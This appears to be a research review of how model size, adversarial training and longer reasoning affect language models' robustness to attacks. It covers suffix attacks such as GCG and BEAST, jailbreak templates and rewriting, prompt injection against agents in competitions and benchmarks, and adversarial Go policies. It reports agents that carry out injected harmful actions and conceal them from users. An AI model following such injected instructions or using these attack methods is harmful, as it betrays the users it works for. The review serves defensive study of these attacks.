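Text needs a different threat model from photographs, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. Studies of language models often let the attacker add a few tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) but not change the rest of the input. Howe and colleagues did this in the first large public study of how robustness changes with the size of a language model. They also varied how much compute the attacker and the defender use, to estimate which side gains an advantage as model size and both sides' compute increase together.

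### Models, tasks and attacks

The team used ten Pythia models, all trained on the same set of about 300 billion tokens. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two answers. The resulting classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a more capable family whose training data are not public.

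Four of the six classification tasks use natural text. The model has to recognise spam emails (Spam), tell positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB), or choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations (Helpful and Harmless). The other two are artificial. The model has to check whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch) or decide which of two words is longer (WordLength). In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 receive harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model answers a request it had previously refused.

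Model sizes are easier to compare fairly on classification than on refusal of harmful requests. Before any attack, every classifier was more than 85% accurate, except on Helpful and Harmless, where none reached 75%. The smallest chat model refused only 56% of the harmful requests without an attack, while the largest refused 98%.

All three automated attacks add tokens to the end of the input. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or its budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to improve a string step by step, so it needs the weights. BEAST builds a string one token at a time and needs only the model's outputs. The added tokens can't change which of two words is longer, and for the natural-text tasks the team checked a sample by hand to confirm that the correct answers had stayed the same.

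### Size without adversarial training

Larger Pythia classifiers were often more robust, but not on every task. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference.

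In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the effect on Helpful was unclear. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study is only 28 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that the family's huge training set also matters, since larger models generated much of it.

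Spam and IMDB are both easy tasks on ordinary text, but increasing model size steadily improved robustness on only one of them. A good result on one task therefore does not reliably predict a good result on another.

The results were more regular for the harmful requests, where each larger chat model was harder to attack than the one before. The team attributes this to safety training, which the chat models had received but the classifiers had not.

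### What extra attack compute buys

The attacker's returns were much more regular than the defender's returns to size. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the compute spent on each input, the results roughly followed

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, the task and the attack. The fraction on the left is the odds of success, and the slope $a$ determines how quickly extra compute improves them. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11. That takes 11 times as much compute if $a$ is 1, and 121 times as much if $a$ is 0.5, so a lower slope is better for the defender.

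Against GCG, larger Pythia models generally had lower slopes on the four natural-text tasks, while size made little difference on the two artificial tasks. Against BEAST on Spam, the larger models had steeper slopes.

Every step of an attack runs the model, so attacking a larger model takes more compute even if it is no harder to fool. To account for this, the team divided the attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model. The Pythia models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so model size cancels out and the ratio depends only on the number of attack steps. Larger Pythia models needed more steps to reach a given success rate.

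Attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number of steps. Attacking the larger models still appears to take more compute relative to their pretraining compute, but this depends partly on a guess about how much data they were trained on. The team assumed 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. That difference alone makes the same number of attack steps a 1.7 times larger share of pretraining compute for the larger models.

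Attack success keeps rising with compute, so testing a defence with a small attack budget can make it look much better than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports an example with a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query. After adversarial training against simple edits, such as swapping characters, a modest search for harmful edits succeeded 9% of the time, while a search with four times as many steps and more candidates at each step succeeded 78% of the time.

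### Adversarial training at different sizes

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the original data. They gradually strengthened the training attack from 8 to 64 steps of GCG. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

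Adversarial training usually maintained or improved the language models' accuracy on unaltered inputs, whereas it tends to lower that of image classifiers. One likely reason is that a model can learn to ignore nonsense at the end of an email without ignoring any cue it needs for ordinary emails.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more total compute, because each round uses more in a larger model. Large and small models improved at about the same rate, so larger models that started ahead stayed ahead without widening the gap. This initial advantage therefore seems to be the main reason they needed fewer examples.

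Comparing models after the same number of rounds also slightly disadvantages the small ones. To spend similar compute on every size, the team trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and strengthened the attack gradually over each run. After five rounds, the largest model had trained on 64-step attacks, but the smallest had trained only on attacks of up to about 13 steps.

### Attacks that differ from the training attack

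Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against RandomToken gave much less protection against GCG. It cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less. The team suspects that small models can improve this much by learning to recognise odd endings, which adds little to what larger models already do.

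Larger models stayed more robust when the attacker moved the adversarial string slightly. After adversarial training on Spam with strings at the end of the input, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness against strings placed nine-tenths of the way through, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. On the harder Harmless task, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters did not stay robust when the string moved, although models of that size did on Spam.

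No size of model reliably resisted the string when it came at the start of the input, even though the attack algorithm was the same and only the position had changed. The team ran this test only once per model because it took so much compute. A larger model can extend what it learned to a similar threat model, but even the largest Pythia model had learned something closer to ignoring nonsense at the end of the input than to ignoring it anywhere.

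Robustness also transfers poorly between token swaps and inserted sentences. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, training a 3-billion-parameter reward model against gradient-guided token swaps cut the success rate of those swaps from 95% to 68%. It barely changed the success rate of inserted sentences, which fell from 2.3% to 2.0%, whereas training against insertions cut that rate to 0.03%.

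### The balance between attacker and defender

If both sides keep spending more, the outcome depends on whose spending goes further. For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training, $D$, against the compute that an attacker then needs per input to succeed 2% of the time, $A$. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means that

$$A \propto D^{\,s}.$$

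With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's compute would force the attacker to double theirs as well. All the measured slopes were below 1. If the slope $s$ is 0.5, for example, and the defender uses four times as much compute, the attacker needs only twice as much to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If both sides quadruple their compute, the attacker has twice as much as needed and succeeds more often. At any fixed model size, the attacker therefore gains an advantage when both sides increase compute by the same factor.

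The defender can also use a larger model. If a model ten times as large needed the same number of training rounds and resisted the same number of attack steps, attack and defence would both take ten times as much compute. The point on the plot would move along a line of slope 1, and the ratio of attack compute to defence compute would not change. In the measurements, the lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so the ratio rose, which favours the defender. If this trend continues, a sufficiently large adversarially trained model would take more compute to attack than to defend.

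Even if attacking the model took more compute than defending it, that would not mean that the defender had won, because the two amounts are not directly comparable. The defender does adversarial training once, while the attacker spends compute on every input. On the other hand, an attacker who succeeds on 2% of inputs has to try about 50 on average for one success. The plot also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, which is reasonable if a developer wants that model anyway for its abilities, but not if its only purpose is robustness. It also leaves out compute that a defender spends while the model is answering.

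The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attacker used a different attack or put the string somewhere else. Better defences could improve the slopes. GCG takes a lot of compute to produce training examples, and Howe and colleagues suggest that methods that use less compute, by perturbing a model's internal activations instead of its text, might change the balance between attacker and defender.

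### How fast the cost of defence grows

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyzes the public data from these experiments to quantify the effect of model size. Canale registered the method and decision rule before examining any outcomes. The analysis covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It measures the total compute, including the search for attacked examples, needed to bring the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack down to 10% and keep it there at the next check.

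On Spam, the defence compute needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defence compute ($10^{0.60}$), with a range of 2.6 to 6 times across the interval.

Larger models use compute less efficiently in adversarial training, but this training takes up a smaller share of their total compute. The larger model needs four times as much adversarial training compute to reach the same robustness, while pretraining it on the same text takes ten times as much compute. Adversarial training compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

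An estimate based on the number of training examples gives nearly the same result. That number fell as $N^{-0.42}$, so a model ten times as large needs about 38% as many examples. Each example takes about ten times as much compute to process, so total compute rises by a factor of about 4 (0.38 × 10).

The estimate also supports the shift that Howe and colleagues saw in their plot. A 128-step attack takes ten times as much compute against a model ten times as large, while the defender needs only four times as much to hold the success rate at 10%. The ratio of attack compute to defence compute therefore rises about 2.5-fold.

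The other tasks gave lower exponents:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defence compute for ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

#### How far to trust the exponent

The Spam estimate is fairly stable. Leaving out one model size at a time gives exponents between 0.55 and 0.66, and changing the target from 10% to 5% or 20% gives 0.58 and 0.47, respectively. Under the preregistered rule, size counts as helping only if the whole interval lies below 0.9. After a correction for running eight analyses, the Spam result only just passes, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.89, and the WordLength result fails.

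A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with size. Canale thinks that the longer runs and slowly strengthening attacks probably inflated the compute figures for small models, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared the same recipe, but fitting them alone gives an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether this happened.

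The exponent may also rise with size. Canale proves that if the compute needed for defence is the sum of several parts that grow at different rates, a fit to small models underestimates its growth in large ones. Suppose 99% of this compute grows as $N^{0.5}$ and 1% as $N^{1.2}$. The total grows roughly as $N^{0.55}$ over the first hundredfold increase in size, $N^{0.88}$ over the second and $N^{1.17}$ over the third, at which point defence takes up a growing share of the compute budget. The Spam data curve in this direction, though not significantly ($p = 0.06$).

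The exponent also depends on the defence. After adversarial training against RandomToken, no model reached the 10% target against GCG, so no exponent could be fitted. A spam filter with 2.6 billion parameters is also much smaller than a modern chat model and performs a much simpler task, so the exponent for chat models could be quite different.

### Chat models and cheaper attacks

For chat models, the benefit of size depends heavily on the attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute it takes to jailbreak a model, or get it to answer a request it should refuse. They compared GCG with two attacks that don't need the model's weights. In one, a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and the other puts the request into ready-made templates. For three Qwen2.5 chat models, the table gives the compute needed to succeed on half of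 the requests, in trillions of arithmetic operations, and the success rate within ten attempts.

| Parameters | GCG: compute | GCG: success | Rewriting: compute | Rewriting: success | Templates: compute | Templates: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 33.9 | 97% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 38.9 | 97% | 22.8 | 94% |

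The compute needed for GCG rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compute needed for templates rose only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

The 20-fold figure exaggerates the protection, though. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of GCG takes about 15 times as much compute, which accounts for most of the increase. The success rates are more informative. GCG's success rate fell moderately, from 99% to 73%, while the rates for the other two attacks barely fell. An attacker can choose whichever effective method needs the least compute, so the gain against GCG matters little if templates still succeed 94% of the time.

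An attacker can also prepare an attack without running the larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared GCG strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them against a different, 8-billion-parameter model. The strings succeeded 15% of the time, far less than a direct attack usually does, but the compute needed to prepare them did not depend on the target's size. This weakens the hope that the balance will shift towards the defender as models grow, because that hope depends partly on larger models taking more compute to attack.

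Models of the same size can differ greatly in robustness depending on how they were trained. The success rate of template attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models was 50% after the first stage of training on instructions and 90% after two further stages. Training a 4-billion-parameter model specifically for safety reduced the success rate of rewriting attacks from 98% to 75% but raised that of GCG from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the effects differed because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

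Comparisons across families are harder to interpret for the same reason. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger chat models tended to be more robust, but it tested only seven, and the correlation of −0.64 could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.12$). Attacks succeeded 62% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 31% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. An earlier benchmark that Canale cites found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

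### Human attackers

Human attackers, unlike search algorithms, write ordinary sentences and change tactics during a conversation. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make Anthropic's models produce harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

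The team tested four versions of the model at each size. The first had almost no safety measures, and the second had a long prompt with examples of good behaviour. The third generated 16 answers each time, and a preference model chose the least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

Judging by the preference model's harmlessness scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. Similarly, size helped more reliably against automated attacks in models with safety training.

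However, the RLHF models had been trained to earn high scores of the same kind, so part of the trend may mean only that larger models got better at earning them. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any version. Those ratings are noisy, since reviewers who reread a sample of the conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

The crowdworkers also missed some weaknesses. In informal tests, Ganguli and colleagues got harmful answers from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack that does not appear in the crowdworkers' data.

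### Where larger models did worse

Some attacks work better against larger models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* gives an example with reward models of three sizes, which were trained on 26 million comparisons between answers, probably without adversarial training. In the first three attacks below, the attacker edits a bad answer until it outscores a good one. In the last, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up.

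| Parameters | Simple edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Natural-looking word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The largest reward model was about as easy to fool with edits as the smallest, and inserted sentences raised the scores it gave about four times as often. These insertions rarely worked on any of the models, but the trend should concern developers who use reward models to train other models. A model trained this way searches for answers that score well, which is in effect an attack on the reward model, so it can learn to exploit even rare mistakes.

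Larger models also seem more susceptible to long prompts filled with examples of bad behaviour. Research from 2024, cited by both Howe and colleagues and Canale, found that such prompts can overcome the safety training of leading models, and that larger models need fewer examples. A plausible explanation is that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their prompts, whether useful or harmful. If so, this weakness comes from an ability that developers want, and making models larger will tend to strengthen both. Howe and colleagues note that longer prompts may succeed because they contain more bad examples or because models built to read long texts are more vulnerable, and that nobody has separated these two causes.

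## Deployed models and agents: does robustness come with capability?

The controlled tests of Pythia and Qwen2.5 compared models whose sizes are public. Companies rarely publish parameter counts for the most widely used models, so studies of those models usually compare robustness with capability, measured by a score on difficult exam questions. A model may score well because it is large, but also because it had better data, trained longer or reasons more before it answers. A link between capability and robustness is therefore only indirect evidence about size.

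Companies also differ in how they train models to resist attacks and in the safeguards they add, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested five language models that controlled a simulated robot and read text labels on objects. Three malicious labels fooled both a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters every time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model always resisted the plainest label but never the other two. Dorzhiev concludes that size does not predict robustness, but acknowledges that the models also differ in family, safety training and provider. The label's text also reaches the model as a message from its user, so a model that obeys it may simply be good at following instructions.

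These labels are an example of prompt injection, an attack that places malicious instructions where a model will read them, so that it follows them as if they were legitimate. Prompt injection matters most for agents, models that can act by running code, sending emails or clicking through websites. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in outside material, such as an email the user asks the agent to summarise.

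### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports roughly 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. In this competition and the later one, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so it depends on the attackers' skill as well as the model.

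The organisers then tried the successful attacks on other models and compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not proportionally more robust.

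That is a demanding standard, because size could improve robustness a little without improving it in proportion. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier, the fitted formula predicts that ten times the parameters would add only about two points of robust accuracy. The GPT comparison is evidence against a large benefit from size, but it can't rule out a small one.

The organisers also made a benchmark from 4,700 of the best attacks. In 2025, ten tries were enough to make most models break nearly every rule tested. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped using this benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's account of how it tested that model. Larger models may have contributed to this progress, but so may training against similar attacks.

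*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, which used only indirect injections. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

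The correlation between GPQA score and success rate was −0.31, with a p-value of 0.3. If capability and robustness were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear in about three samples out of ten. Even if the correlation is real, it would account for only about a tenth of the variation in success rate between models.

The pattern was more regular across the three Claude 4.5 models, where the attack success rate fell with model size, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. With only three models, however, chance alone would produce this order one time in six. The settings also differed, since only Haiku reasoned before answering. If reasoning protects against injection, the comparison understates the larger models' advantage.

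### How both patterns can hold

Larger models can be more robust within every company even if capability and robustness seem unrelated across the industry. The table shows an invented example with two companies that each sell three models.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, capability score | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Company A, attack success rate | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Company B, capability score | 70 | 80 | 90 |
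| Company B, attack success rate | 9% | 8% | 7% |

Within each company, the attack success rate is one point lower for every extra 10 points of capability. But across all six models, the correlation between capability and attack success is +0.28, so the more capable models look slightly easier to attack. This is because Company B's models are more capable on average, and its training protects them less well.

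The competition results look similar. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability. In their main example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Part of that gap arises because Gemini was especially vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, which Kimi K2 was not tested on. Even without those scenarios, Gemini would have had the highest attack success rate of all the models.

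A trend within one model family is better evidence about size than a comparison between companies, but it isn't a controlled experiment. A company may give its largest model more safety training or finish it later, with better methods. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier, although the names suggest that Lite is smaller.

Robust models also share weaknesses with fragile ones. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, 44% to 81% worked, depending on the model. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, worked on Opus. Switching to another company's model would therefore give little protection against someone who can already beat the most robust one.

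### Agents that complete the attacker's task too

A newer benchmark gives mixed evidence on whether larger models are more robust. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing faulty software or deploying a system. Malicious instructions of 56 kinds were planted in the files, program output and other material that an agent would read during the task. A language model judged whether these instructions had influenced the agent's actions.

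| Family | Smaller model | Attack success | Larger model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3 billion parameters | 29.9% | 8 billion parameters | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion parameters | 18.7% | 27 billion parameters | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion parameters | 20.9% | 32 billion parameters | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | Nano | 8.4% | Full model | 26.3% |

The full GPT-5 model was worse at resisting injected instructions than its smallest version, partly because it was thorough. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated the instructions as a necessary step in the user's task, so it carried them out and then did the rest of the work. It completed 94.3% of users' tasks while under attack.

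A weak model may also follow an injection without completing the attacker's task. Besides the judge, the team used automatic checks for concrete damage, such as a stolen file or a changed password. For the smallest Llama model, the judge found compromise in 29.9% of runs, but the checks found damage in only 16.2%. For GPT-5, the figures were almost equal, at 26.3% and 25.8%. Counting only completed attacks can therefore make a weak model look more robust than it is.

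Across models, the attack success rate correlated at −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. This is close to the figure from the second competition. The attack success rate correlated more strongly, at about 0.50, with the average length of a model's runs on the same tasks without an attack. Within any one model, longer runs were no more likely to end in compromise, so length itself may not be the cause, even though longer runs might give an agent more chances to come across malicious text.

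Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest success rate in the benchmark, at 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut many of its runs short, so the low figure is not a sign of robustness. The automatic checks found damage in 11.4% of its runs, compared with 8.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The software around a model also affects how often attacks succeed. The team replayed 456 successful attacks on the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22% worked again. In a separate test on especially vulnerable tasks, they explicitly told five models to ignore instructions in files and other outside material. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, a much larger change than any difference between model sizes in the table.

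### Models of one generation in 2026

Anthropic's July system card compares three Claude 5 models, again without giving their sizes. Anthropic describes its recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, and Mythos 5 is broadly the most capable of the three. The first three columns below give the share of individual attack attempts that succeeded. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, on a benchmark from a later round of Gray Swan's competitions. All the models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

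| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 2.6% |

The models did not rank in the same order of robustness on all four tests. The least capable model was the hardest to attack in coding and browsing and the easiest in the other two. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the computer-use test had only 14 scenarios and all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of them. The difference in browsing is too large to be noise, because attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5.

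That difference disappeared when Anthropic added a filter for suspicious incoming text and another for dangerous outgoing actions. With both filters, none of the 1,290 browsing attacks on each model succeeded. Model size may matter much less for this kind of attack if a company can use such filters, at least until attackers adapt to them.

The same card includes three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An attacker had a 20.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Sol, the most capable version, compared with 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Within this generation, the more capable versions were more robust. But Sol was hardly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, against which the attacker's chance was 20.8%. Anthropic tested these models through OpenAI's public service, which may add safeguards of its own.

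In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results on an expanded version of the 15-attempt benchmark. An attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. Anthropic considers Fable 5 at least as capable overall as Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, although Google generally uses the name Flash for its lighter models.

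A different attack reversed the ranking. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then used it on the newer models. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 0.3% on Sonnet 5. Whether the more capable model looks safer therefore depends on which test is used.

Some of the September figures also describe more than one model. When a cybersecurity or biology filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in about half of the coding runs on the 15-attempt benchmark, where Anthropic found that the switch did not make the system less robust. The switch might matter more against the automated attacker, which had succeeded fairly often against Opus 4.8 in July. That attacker's measured success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, while its rate against Sonnet 5 did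 not change.

### Go programs that stayed exploitable

Capability is much easier to establish in Go, because the best programs clearly play better than any person. FAR.AI researchers and their collaborators trained an opponent that beat KataGo, even though amateur players could easily beat that opponent. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, and KataGo did not respond in time. Letting KataGo search longer before each move made the attack harder but did not stop it.

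In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first added hand-made examples of the attack to KataGo's training. The second used repeated adversarial training, with a new attacker trained to beat each improved version. The third replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

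Some of the defended programs resisted already known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring trick. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular versions of the trick but not the general rule, much as the Pythia models learned to ignore nonsense at the end of an email but not at the beginning.

None of the defences was a much larger network, so these results do not show whether size would have helped.

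### Longer reasoning instead of a larger model

A developer can also use extra compute by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Reasoning time is easier to study than model size because researchers can vary it without changing the weights or training.

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes models more robust, using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with no adversarial training against the attacks. In one set of tests, the model was told to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. One attack filled the passage with many worked examples of the wrong behaviour. It succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number, its success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for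 longer.

A little reasoning sometimes made the attack more successful. The team thinks this is because the model needs some reasoning to work out what the attacker wants, such as multiplying the right answer by seven. With more reasoning, the model did the user's task instead.

Longer reasoning also protected the model when it answered questions using a web page that contained injected instructions. In most settings, the attack success rate fell to zero. Longer reasoning helped little when another language model kept rewriting a request for harmful information. The rewritten requests often showed no sign of bad intent, so it was unclear whether a helpful answer broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result mainly to ambiguous rules and a mismatch with the grading.

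The team also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The attackers did not know which level they faced. The team then tried the attacks that succeeded at each level on the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
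| Success of attacks from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts to beat as the lowest. However, there was no clear improvement from level 2 to level 4, and people still broke the model at every level.

Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack. It must distinguish instructions from data, there must be rules about what it may do, it must know those rules, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. They argue that longer reasoning helps only with the last requirement. This may be why longer reasoning works well when the rules are clear and poorly when they are vague.

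#### A test with open models

In July 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues published a reply, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, based on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They limited the number of reasoning tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer immediately, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, correctly ignored about 35% of injected instructions when limited to 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% when limited to 16,000. It resisted about 60% of attempts to extract a secret from its instructions at the lower limit and about 80% at the higher one. These gains are large but require up to 160 times as many reasoning tokens. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions, so longer reasoning may mainly have helped them remember and apply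 that rule.

Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning helps little when it is unclear what the model should refuse.

#### When longer reasoning hurts

The benefit can reverse if an attacker can read the model's reasoning. Suppose that each reasoning token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it. The probability that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals something is then at least

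$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens do not all carry the same risk, but the calculation shows how a danger that is negligible in a short chain can become serious in a long one.

Wu and colleagues found the predicted decline when they judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. On the prompt-injection test, the robustness of a 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as they raised the limit. The practical harm depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret succeeds as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but one who wants the model to follow an injected instruction fails if the model considers the instruction while reasoning and then rejects it.

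Hiding the reasoning does not help if the model can use tools while it reasons, because it may take a harmful action before it gives its final answer. In a simulation of this setting, the robustness of a Phi-4 reasoning model fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model had no real tools, so this is only preliminary evidence about agents with real tools.

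An attacker can also try to shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made models reason less, which made them easier to fool. It worked much better on o1-mini than on the larger o1-preview, so size and longer reasoning may protect a model together in this case. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning, but the team did not test how well this would catch attacks.

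#### Reasoning in deployed agents

Results from deployed agents are mixed too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, the success rate was 30% with reasoning and 35% without.

In Anthropic's July results, reasoning cut the success rate of coding attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised that of browsing attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%. Similar comparisons for the newer Claude 5 models in those results are unreliable, because Gray Swan later found that the models had been reasoning in its "without thinking" runs. In the corrected coding results, reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 3.61% to 2.68% but raised it against Sonnet 5 from 0.15% to 0.3%.
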